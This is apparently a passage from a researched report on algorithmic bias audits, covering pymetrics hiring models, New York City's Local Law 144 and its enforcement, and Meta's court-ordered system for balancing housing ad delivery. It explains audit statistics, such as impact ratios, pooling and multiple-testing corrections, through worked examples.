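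Fewer false matches also might not mean fewer wrongful arrests, because officers decide what to do with a match. Wilding and Boffey found that police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. However, forces that keep poor records may not notice wrongful arrests. Parliament's research office, POST, reports that facial recognition was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. When an MP asked how many people the bias had led police to misidentify, Jones gave no estimate and referred to the coming inspection. Nobody can tell whether a correction has protected anyone until the police record what follows each match.

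### How often audits lead to change

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, looked for patterns across 341 academic papers on audits from 2018 to 2022, as well as audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, consultants and law firms. Only some of these audits had led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Results such as a product recall, a redesign or a ban were "fairly uncommon".

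The survey links an audit's success to its design, its methods and the institutions around it, and treats communicating the results as a stage of the audit. Outside auditors often lack data and risk retaliation from the system's owner. Buolamwini and Gebru could test products that anyone could buy, and they named the companies when they published the results. The National Physical Laboratory had better access, but its client decided when to release the results, and the police had abandoned their correction more than a year before the release.

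The survey cannot provide a success rate for bias audits. Its 341 papers include audits of other problems and commentary on auditing itself. Birhane and colleagues drew them mainly from computing conferences and left out general science journals and economics research, which excludes the health score study, published in *Science*, and probably the tax return study. The survey could therefore be missing both well-known successes and well-known failures.

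Published follow-ups are a poor guide to how often audits work, because researchers have more reason to retest a system that its owner claims to have fixed, and an owner who has fixed it has more reason to share data. Suppose that 100 audits find bias and 10 of the owners correct it. If researchers retest all 10 corrected systems but only 5 of the other 90, then 10 of the 15 follow-ups will show an improvement, even though only 10 of the 100 audits led to one. Auditors could prevent this by setting a date for a second test when they publish the first, and reporting the result whether or not the owner has done anything.

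## Why can a system pass an audit and still discriminate?

A second audit can miss the same problem as the first if both use the wrong comparison. Pymetrics, a vendor of game-based hiring tests, corrected its models for bias before employers used them and passed audits in 2020, 2023 and 2025. But the auditors had answered narrower questions than a buyer might assume, and Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions they could test.

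### How pymetrics checked a model before launch

Pymetrics trains a model to score how applicants for a particular role play its games. An employer may use the same model for several vacancies, so the 1,746 positions in the study shared 555 models. To correct bias, pymetrics tests each model on a separate "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each demographic group. A data scientist searches for a set of game features that predicts well and meets the four-fifths rule. If no model passes, pymetrics does not launch one.

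Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues audited this process in 2020 and reported the results the next year in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. They read the code for seven completed models and had the full data for one. The code calculated impact ratios correctly, and the models did not use race or sex as inputs. The auditors fed the training process distorted data about employees but could not get a biased model past the check. They found that some groups had more missing game results than others. Pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value, and other ways of filling them did not change the verdict.

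The software did not stop data scientists from skipping the bias test. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors considered reasonable. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits of the audit. The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or how pymetrics checked its models after launch.

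### Test players and real applicants

The models in the audit had passed tests on a "bias group", made up of people who had applied for some job through pymetrics and had chosen to state their race, rather than on the applicants for the job in question. Wilson and colleagues warned that they could not establish how well the bias group represented those applicants.

Suppose a bank's hiring model recommends 50% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B in a bias audit, an impact ratio of 0.9. The bank then recruits most of its group A applicants through finance courses and most of its group B applicants through a general careers fair. The same model might recommend 60% of these group A applicants and 42% of these group B applicants, which would lower the ratio to 0.7.

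The remedy is to repeat the test on real applicants soon after launch and at regular intervals. Pymetrics told the auditors that it did this and replaced any model that failed. Bommasani and colleagues do not report whether the company had noticed the failures they found or replaced the models involved. An auditor could ask the company for a dated list of failed models and what it did about each.

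A new hiring product may have no data from real applicants to audit. Eightfold AI's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026) reports that the company's interviewing software passed an audit and that some of the data were synthetic. When a system passes an audit on synthetic data, the company should at least say when it will be tested on real people.

### One ratio for hundreds of jobs

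Pymetrics published results for real applicants only in aggregate. Its own researchers found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US law. Pymetrics also passed an audit for New York City's law on hiring software, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), which covers applications from 2022. Across all jobs combined, the software recommended 50.7% of Black applicants and 55.4% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.915.

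Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled applications from 156 employers. They then tested each position separately, leaving out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. The last column corrects for the large number of tests, as explained below.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction |
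|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, 26% of their total, to the 82 positions with adverse impact against them. If they had been selected at the rate of the most successful group in each position, they would have received 11,513 more recommendations, which implies an average gap of 29 percentage points. Asian applicants sent 15% of their applications to the 47 positions with adverse impact against them, and received 29,320 fewer recommendations than they would have at the most successful group's rate.

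A small example shows how pooling can hide such gaps:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 1.10 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 85 of 200 | 0.85 |

Job 1 has adverse impact, with a z-score of 2.9. The pooled figures pass the four-fifths rule, and the gap is not statistically significant (z-score 1.5). But B's success in job 2 does not help the people from B who were turned down for job 1.

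Something similar happened in the pymetrics data. The 11,513 missing recommendations would have raised the pooled selection rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, above the rate for white applicants. Black applicants must therefore have done comparatively well in other positions, or applied more often to positions where the software recommended many people.

Pooling can also create a gap that no employer caused. Suppose 60% of applicants from every group are selected for one job and 30% for another. If 80 of 100 people from group A apply for the first job and 20 for the second, while 20 of 100 from group B apply for the first and 80 for the second, the pooled selection rates are 54% for A and 36% for B, a ratio of 0.67.

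Testing each position separately avoids both errors. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the federal guidelines require this, and call reliance on pooled figures "an improper, or at minimum an incomplete" interpretation. Grouping jobs by occupation still hid adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 15 of 48 positions showed adverse impact, and 8 still did after correction. A vendor could publish the number of positions with adverse impact alongside its pooled ratio.

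Race was missing for about 60% of applicants in the study, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers expect they undercounted the people and positions affected as a result. But applicants who state their race may differ from those who don't, which could raise or lower a position's ratio. The data end in December 2022, so they don't show how current models behave. They also don't show whether the scores predicted job performance.

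### Too few applicants, too many tests

Testing each position separately leaves fewer applicants in each test. Suppose a model would recommend 50% of group A and 35% of group B in the long run, a ratio of 0.7. With 30 applicants from each group, a z-test would find a statistically significant gap only about one time in five. With 200 from each, it would find one about 86% of the time. An auditor who passes any model that shows no significant gap therefore makes passing easier for vendors with little data.

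Auditors could combine several years of applications for the same model and position, and call the result "inconclusive" when the sample is too small to detect a serious gap. BABL AI required pymetrics to calculate the uncertainty in its ratios, but the published tables don't include margins of error. Its rules also let a company omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of applicants. In the 2022 data, this excluded 8,693 people of two or more races, which is easily enough for a reliable estimate.

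Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. If all 772 positions had treated Black and white applicants alike, chance alone would still produce a significant gap against Black applicants in about 19 of them. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit this. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the highest rank k that satisfies

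p-value at rank k ≤ (k ÷ number of tests) × 0.05

and counts the results up to that rank as significant. With 100 tests, the limit is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value and 0.005 for the tenth. The method is meant to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the results it flags, or about 4 of the 82 positions. The true number could be somewhat higher, because the researchers compared each group with whichever group did best, and the best result is often partly luck.

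The correction also removes some real gaps, so the 54 positions it cleared may not be fair. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, since a regulator can investigate only the employers whose positions look bad. Retesting the flagged positions on the next year's applicants would show which gaps persist.

### A stricter cut-off and repeated rejections

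A model can pass at one cut-off and fail at another. Some employers divide the recommended applicants into "recommended" and "highly recommended", and the higher tier typically starts at the 70th percentile. Suppose two groups' scores form bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower:

| Share of A above the cut-off | Share of B above it | Impact ratio |
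|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| 30% | 23.4% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |

A model can pass an audit when used as a first screen but fail when an employer interviews only the top tier. Before launch, pymetrics tested its models with cut-offs at both the 50th and 70th percentiles. BABL AI's audits used only the 50th percentile, as did Bommasani and colleagues. Auditors should test the cut-off that each employer uses.

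Impact ratios don't show whether the same people get rejected everywhere they apply. Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, so one poor performance can affect several applications. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would have left only about 3% without a recommendation.

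The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality, so some of these people may have been poor candidates for all four jobs. But an employer that audits only its own positions can't see whether other employers rejected the same people. The vendor could link each person's results across employers and report how many people in each group it never recommended.

### Combinations of race and sex

Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of four groups, and the software recommends 60 white women, 40 white men, 40 Black women and 60 Black men. Women and men then have the same selection rate, as do Black and white applicants. But the impact ratio for Black women is 0.67.

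Bommasani and colleagues found that 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their own combination of race and sex. Both figures are higher than the 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase comes from comparing each combination with the most successful of eight groups rather than four.

According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics wanted to examine combinations of race and gender, but US regulators did not recognise them. Choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that was not in the regulations could have led to a legal dispute. The 2023 audit did report these combinations, with the lowest ratio being 0.87 for Asian women, but it pooled all the jobs and did not test for differences by age or disability. Vendors can go further than the law requires, as Eightfold AI did by adding age to its audit. Testing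 more groups means smaller samples and more false alarms, so it becomes more important to use several years of data and correct for multiple tests.

### What the auditors could see

Wilson and colleagues had unusually good access to the code, but pymetrics supplied the seven models they audited, selecting five at random from recent work. If 10.6% of models had adverse impact, a random sample of seven would have a 46% chance of including none of them. An auditor would need 27 models for a 95% chance of including at least one, and would then have to test each on enough real applicants to detect the adverse impact.

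Pymetrics also paid for the audit, through a grant to Northeastern University. To protect their independence, the auditors received the money before they delivered their findings, published the contract and budget, and kept the right to report bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix them. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the paper states that these four did not alter the audit's methods or results. The agreed scope probably matters more than the payment, because even an unpaid auditor who tested only the bias group would have missed adverse impact among real applicants.

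Pymetrics calculated the selection rates itself, and its auditor, BABL AI, inspected documents, interviewed staff and checked samples of the data. The published summary contains an error that a recalculation should have caught. One table lists 197,821 men, but another, which divides the men by race, adds up to 237,416. The labels for men and women are probably swapped in the first table, since women have the higher selection rate in nearly every racial group in the second. The system passes either way, because the lower ratio is 0.975 whichever sex it belongs to, but the first table may show the wrong sex as disadvantaged.

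According to the summary, the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free", but buyers may not read that far. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the 2026 study, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that people tend to take an audit's result at face value, and that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice.

Auditors could do better if they chose the models themselves and calculated the ratios from raw records. Bommasani and colleagues had such records, but only because pymetrics volunteered them. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and the researchers had to delete the data when the agreement expired, so nobody can use their copy to check the analysis. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They suggest that lawmakers consider requiring researcher access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for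 very large online platforms.

### The vendor's response

The data agreement allowed pymetrics to start repairs when it learned of negative findings, and to have those repairs described in the publication. The paper mentions none. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Marketplace could not reach pymetrics either.

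pymetrics' most detailed recent statement, *Understanding Your Assessment*, predates the study. It accompanies the 2025 audit and says the results show that the assessments "are fair". In that audit's data, from 2024, Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the main racial groups (59.0%, compared with 57.1% for white applicants), whereas two years earlier they had the lowest.

The models may have improved, or Black applicants may have applied for different jobs. The audit cannot show which explanation is right, because it again pools every position, and race was unknown for two-thirds of applicants. Harver could settle much of the question by publishing how many positions had adverse impact each year.

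## What have laws that require published bias audits achieved?

BABL AI audited pymetrics under a New York City law that bars employers from using some kinds of hiring software unless an independent auditor has measured the software's bias and the results are public. The city was the first place to require bias audits of commercial software. Researchers and state auditors have since examined how many employers publish results, how reliable the results are, and how the city enforces the law.

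### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants or employees seeking promotion, but only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which has enforced the law since July 2023, defined this narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

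Suppose an employer chooses whom to interview by weighting a software score at 40%, experience at 30% and a written test at 30%. The law covers this software. If the employer weights all three equally, the law no longer applies, even though the same software is scoring the same applicants.

The employer, not the vendor, must make sure that an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of answers to common questions, auditors may not have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but they need no licence or approval. Employers that use the same tool can share an audit if each has contributed data or is new to the tool. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP sets no standard.

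The employer then publishes the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The employer must also publish how many people the audit left out because their sex or race was unknown.

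Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that a tool will assess them, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics it considers. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the rule does not require the employer to offer one.

The City of New York penalty schedule sets fines at $375 for a first violation and $1,500 from the third. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a full year could cost about half a million dollars.

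Local Law 144 sets no limit on the disparity an audit can show. DCWP's rule includes a sample audit of a "culture fit" score in which 75% of Hispanic men but 25% of Asian women score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool without breaking that law. Other discrimination laws would still apply, but a different city agency enforces those.

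### How publication was meant to reduce discrimination

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, describe the reasoning behind the law. Applicants would learn how a tool treats people like them and could avoid employers with bad audit results. To protect their reputations, employers would demand fairer software from vendors. A new market for audits would spread better practice.

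For applicants to pressure employers into using fairer software, employers have to publish the audit figures, and applicants have to find them, understand them and have somewhere else to apply. Enough applicants then have to stay away for the employer to notice, and the employer has to persuade its vendor to change the model. Even a well-informed applicant cannot tell whether a human recruiter would be fairer, because the law does not require impact ratios for decisions that people make without software.

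### Missing audits and "null compliance"

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites for audits and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) checked the students' findings and gave employers a chance to correct them.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
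|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may use no hiring software, or may have decided that the law does not cover the software it uses. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have hidden an unfavourable audit, or have posted the audit where the students did not look. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many are required to, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

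The share of covered employers that had published audits was 5% if all 267 employers used tools that the law covers, and 100% if only the 14 in the first row did. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, but nobody outside those companies could check this. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about lower-paid work.

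Audits are hard to find because New York City keeps no central collection of them. Fleischer-Black located results from five companies for an early news report, *NYC AI Audit Law*. Wright and colleagues had found audits from 14 employers within a month of the start of enforcement. The students who searched often found nothing after clicking through 17 to 19 pages of a website. None of the audit reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

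### What the published audits show

Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in 13 reports, and only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

These results are compatible, because a full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations. If each ratio independently had a 3% chance of falling below 0.8, half of all full audits would contain at least one that did. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, because many groups are small. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing men and women without regard to race.

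Many audits provide little evidence of how an employer treats its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of audits, and pooling results across jobs can hide adverse impact in individual jobs, as it did at pymetrics. About 16% of audit reports used test data. Some of these used randomly generated scores, which provide no evidence of how a tool treats people. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the group that has the highest selection rate.

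Employers with bad results also have reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. A published low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that an employer may be liable for an AI tool's disparate impact if it cannot justify using the tool. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client that the city's fine for not publishing is a smaller risk than a lawsuit.

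If employers withhold bad results, published ratios can improve without any change in hiring. Suppose the lowest ratio in each audit is 0.9 at five employers and 0.7 at five others. When all ten publish, the average is 0.8. If the five with the lower ratios publish nothing the next year, the published average rises to 0.9, although all ten still use the same software in the same way.

### How missing data could reverse a result

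In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Several audits lacked this information for far more people than they included. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that each group could have had:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

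Here "selected" and "applicants" count only people known to belong to the group. The group's selection rate is lowest if everyone whose group is unknown belongs to it and was rejected, and highest if they all belong to it and were selected. Dividing these two rates by the rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

In another sample audit from DCWP's rule, the software selected 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.84. The audit left out 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. The table shows how the ratio would change under different assumptions about these people, if the selection rate for white applicants stayed the same.

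| Assumption about the 250 people | Black applicants selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audit | 170 of 390 | 43.6% | 0.843 |
| 22 are Black, none selected | 170 of 412 | 41.3% | 0.798 |
| 38 are Black, none selected | 170 of 428 | 39.7% | 0.768 |
| 38 are Black, all selected | 208 of 428 | 48.6% | 0.940 |
| All 250 are Black, none selected | 170 of 640 | 26.6% | 0.514 |

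The ratio would fall below 0.8 if the 250 applicants of unknown race or sex included just 22 rejected Black applicants. If the share of Black people among the 250 is the same as among applicants of known race, about 38 are Black. The ratio would then fall below 0.8 only if the software had selected six or fewer of the 38, or at most 16%, compared with 44% of the Black applicants in the audit. The result could therefore be reversed, but only if the Black applicants among the 250 did much worse than those in the audit.

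Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the applicants whose group was unknown belonged to one group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. The figure was 28% when they instead divided these applicants among the groups in proportion to the known applicants. Both percentages show how missing data could affect the ratios, but they don't estimate how many tools are biased.

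Auditors could narrow these ranges without learning anyone's race by reporting how many people of unknown race the software selected. Those decisions are on record, but the law requires audits to report only the number of people whose race is unknown. If the audit in the example reported that the software selected 125 of the 250 people of unknown race, at most 125 rejected Black applicants could be missing from the count, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.64.

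### What the auditors encountered

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors approved of the law's aims but did not think it worked well. Many complained that its scope was too open to interpretation. Those who knew how the city had drafted it said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied for a weaker definition of the tools it covers. Campaigners had asked DCWP to delete the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt.

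Getting the data was a common obstacle. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the data and may refuse to release them. Some clients had never collected data on sex or ethnicity and believed that this made bias impossible. DCWP forbids auditors from inferring applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said that the practice continued, often based on people's names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women.

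The rules also let auditors choose which records to analyse. One interviewee said a dishonest auditor could easily select data that would give "stellar results". Interviewees disagreed about how independent an auditor has to be. Some advised the companies they audited, while two pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor.

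### How the city enforced the law

DCWP relies mainly on complaints and had received none by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, because DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

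The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

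New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies and identified one violation. The state comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting. DCI performs bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

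DCWP took the names of all 32 companies from Cornell and ACLU lists of employers that had published audits. Its review therefore covered only employers that had at least tried to comply. DCWP could not have found an employer that used a covered tool and published no audit, which is a more basic violation than publishing a flawed one.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to handle complaints better, review audits more thoroughly and check that employers renew them each year. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to look for violations when no one had complained, or to pursue all the possible violations the comptroller had identified. The accepted changes could improve the audits that employers publish, but they will do little to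 identify employers that haven't published one.

Recent legislation has dealt mainly with New York City's own use of automated decision systems. The New York City Council (2025) voted in November 2025 to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to oversee that use. The council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect city employees. Neither measure changes what Local Law 144 requires of private employers. DCWP's official page on that law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists the 2021 law and its implementing rule but no amendment. In August 2026, a briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the comptroller's audit as the notable development under the law.

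### Did employers stop using the tools?

Some employers responded by using less software. One of the 26 that replied to Wright and colleagues had stopped using covered tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service also reported that employers were backing away from such tools, and that two of the 25 companies known to have posted audits had removed them. Those two companies may still have been using the software.

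Other employers may have kept the software and described its role differently. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that many employers avoid the law by pointing to human involvement in their decisions. Wright and colleagues found one employer that published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Some employers stated on their websites that they did not rely solely on software, which alone does not exempt them. But employers that claim an exemption may always have used their software as a minor factor. To show that employers reclassified their tools because of the law, researchers would need to compare hiring procedures from before and after July 2023.

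Abandoning a tool also does not necessarily make hiring fairer. If the software selected women at 0.85 times the rate of men, women are worse off when the recruiters who replace it have a ratio of 0.75 and better off when their ratio is 0.95. The employer no longer has to publish a bias audit, so the public cannot tell which happened.

### Hiring outcomes and the case for disclosure

None of these studies measures whether Local Law 144 changed who got interviews or jobs. Wright and colleagues conclude that the law as it stands makes this impossible to establish from public information. Comparing audits over time does not solve the problem, because Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these appeared to reuse data from the same period. Employers also posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier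 results.

A researcher with access to employers' records could compare each employer's hiring in New York City with its hiring for similar jobs elsewhere, before and after enforcement began. If the gap between groups narrowed more in the city, the law would be a plausible cause. The comparison could miss improvements that a vendor made for all its customers, since these would help applicants in other cities too. The researcher would also have to follow applicants to the final decision and include employers that stopped using software. Some of the necessary data should exist, because federal rules require employers to keep anonymised demographic records of their hiring, according to Groves and colleagues.

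Defenders of the law argue that it is too early to judge it by its effect on hiring. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues called the law a "first pancake", which always turns out badly but makes the next ones possible. Another said that preparing for an audit had led clients to document their software and had given staff terms for discussing it. Wright and colleagues, who criticize the law, think it is most likely to bring change by making employers measure their results and ask whether they need the tools.

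Some evidence supports this defence. By late 2024, 11 organisations had conducted audits under the law, and Gerchick and colleagues had used the published results to document common errors. Without published audits, the comptroller could not have compared its own findings with the city's. But the claims about changes inside companies come mainly from auditors, who benefit from demand for their services. Some told Groves and colleagues that advising clients paid better than auditing them.

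Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the city collect every audit in one place, keep the old versions, and require employers to register an audit before using a tool. Wright and colleagues would define the covered tools by what the software produces, so that employers could not escape the law by changing how much weight they say they give a score. With these changes, researchers could see which employers use such tools and follow their results from year to year.

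## Does a legal duty to fix the bias change the result?

New York City's Local Law 144 lets an employer publish a poor impact ratio and keep using the software that produced it. Under a duty to correct, the employer would have to reduce the disparity between groups or face a penalty. Meta took on such a duty in 2022, when it settled a federal lawsuit over housing advertisements on Facebook. It agreed to numerical limits on how far the audience for an ad could differ, by sex and race, from the people eligible to see it.

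### From outside audits to a court order

On Facebook, the advertiser picks a target audience, and Meta's software then decides which members of that audience see the ad. Nearly six years before the settlement, ProPublica revealed that housing advertisers could exclude African Americans from their target audience. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues later tested the software by buying pairs of ads with the same neutral targeting, so differences in who saw them could not come from the advertiser's choice of audience. They found differences by both sex and race.

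In a first settlement in 2019, Meta agreed with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, to change its tools for choosing audiences. A later audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues found that those tools still produced biased audiences.

The federal government sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that its ad delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. A court approved the settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed. That sum is trivial for Meta, and the settlement's more important terms required it to build a new delivery system and meet targets for it. The two sides agreed on the targets in January 2023, and the Justice Department announced that Meta would remain under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

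### How Meta adjusts who sees an ad

Meta calls its correction the Variance Reduction System. It compares two shares for each group. The eligible share is the group's part of all the ads, from any advertiser, that the target audience saw in the previous 30 days. The delivered share is the group's part of the times that Meta showed this particular ad. Each showing is called an impression. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

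variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men get 40% of the impressions and women get 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Moving a tenth of all impressions from women to men would reduce the variance to zero. Meta calculates the variance separately for sex, which users state themselves, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes.

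The system corrects a gap by changing the ad's bids. Whenever a user is about to see an ad, Meta's software holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user, and the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user acts on the ad + quality score

Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so it loses to a rival ad worth 0.28. If too few men have seen the housing ad, the system might multiply the bid by 1.2 for a user whose view would narrow the gap. This raises the total value to 0.29, and the housing ad wins.

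The part of the system that chooses between raising and lowering a bid receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race. It can shift impressions between groups only if the summary contains some information about group membership, so proxies help to correct the bias here. Advertisers never learn how the system changed their bids or what the changes cost them.

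### The targets and Meta's results

The settlement does not require every housing ad to reach a balanced audience. It sets the share of ads whose variance must be at most 10%, and the share whose variance must be at most 5%. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid and the Justice Department accepted, checked the results every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers January to April 2024:

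| Variance | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Meta met all eight targets, one of them by only 1.3 points. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but this offers limited reassurance because Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad. Guidehouse had no individual records and used invented data to test how Meta sampled users and estimated race. It reported that Meta had left some ads out of the calculation because they belonged to more than one category. It also reported that Meta, while following up Guidehouse's earlier tests, had found a software fault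 that made some samples too small in early January. Neither problem was large enough to change the result.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies gaps in the targets. Variance is calculated from impressions rather than people, so if 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero. The targets also give an ad with a thousand impressions the same weight as one with a million. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet an 81% target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta did this, but they recommend that the reviewer check for it.

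A company can also lower the variance without showing the ad to more people from the neglected group. Suppose an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men, once each, and half of the eligible audience is women and half is men. Showing the ad to only 400 women would remove the variance, but 200 fewer women would see it and no more men would.

### The same ad with and without the correction

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help by running the same ad twice, once with a housing label and once without. They assumed the label turns on the correction and changes nothing else about delivery. Meta may reject a housing ad without the label, so they advertised other things, such as a hair product, golf, college courses and insurance. They ran 36 pairs, spent $20 on each ad, and targeted lists of North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

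Without the correction, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. There was less variance by sex to correct, since it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 uncorrected ads.

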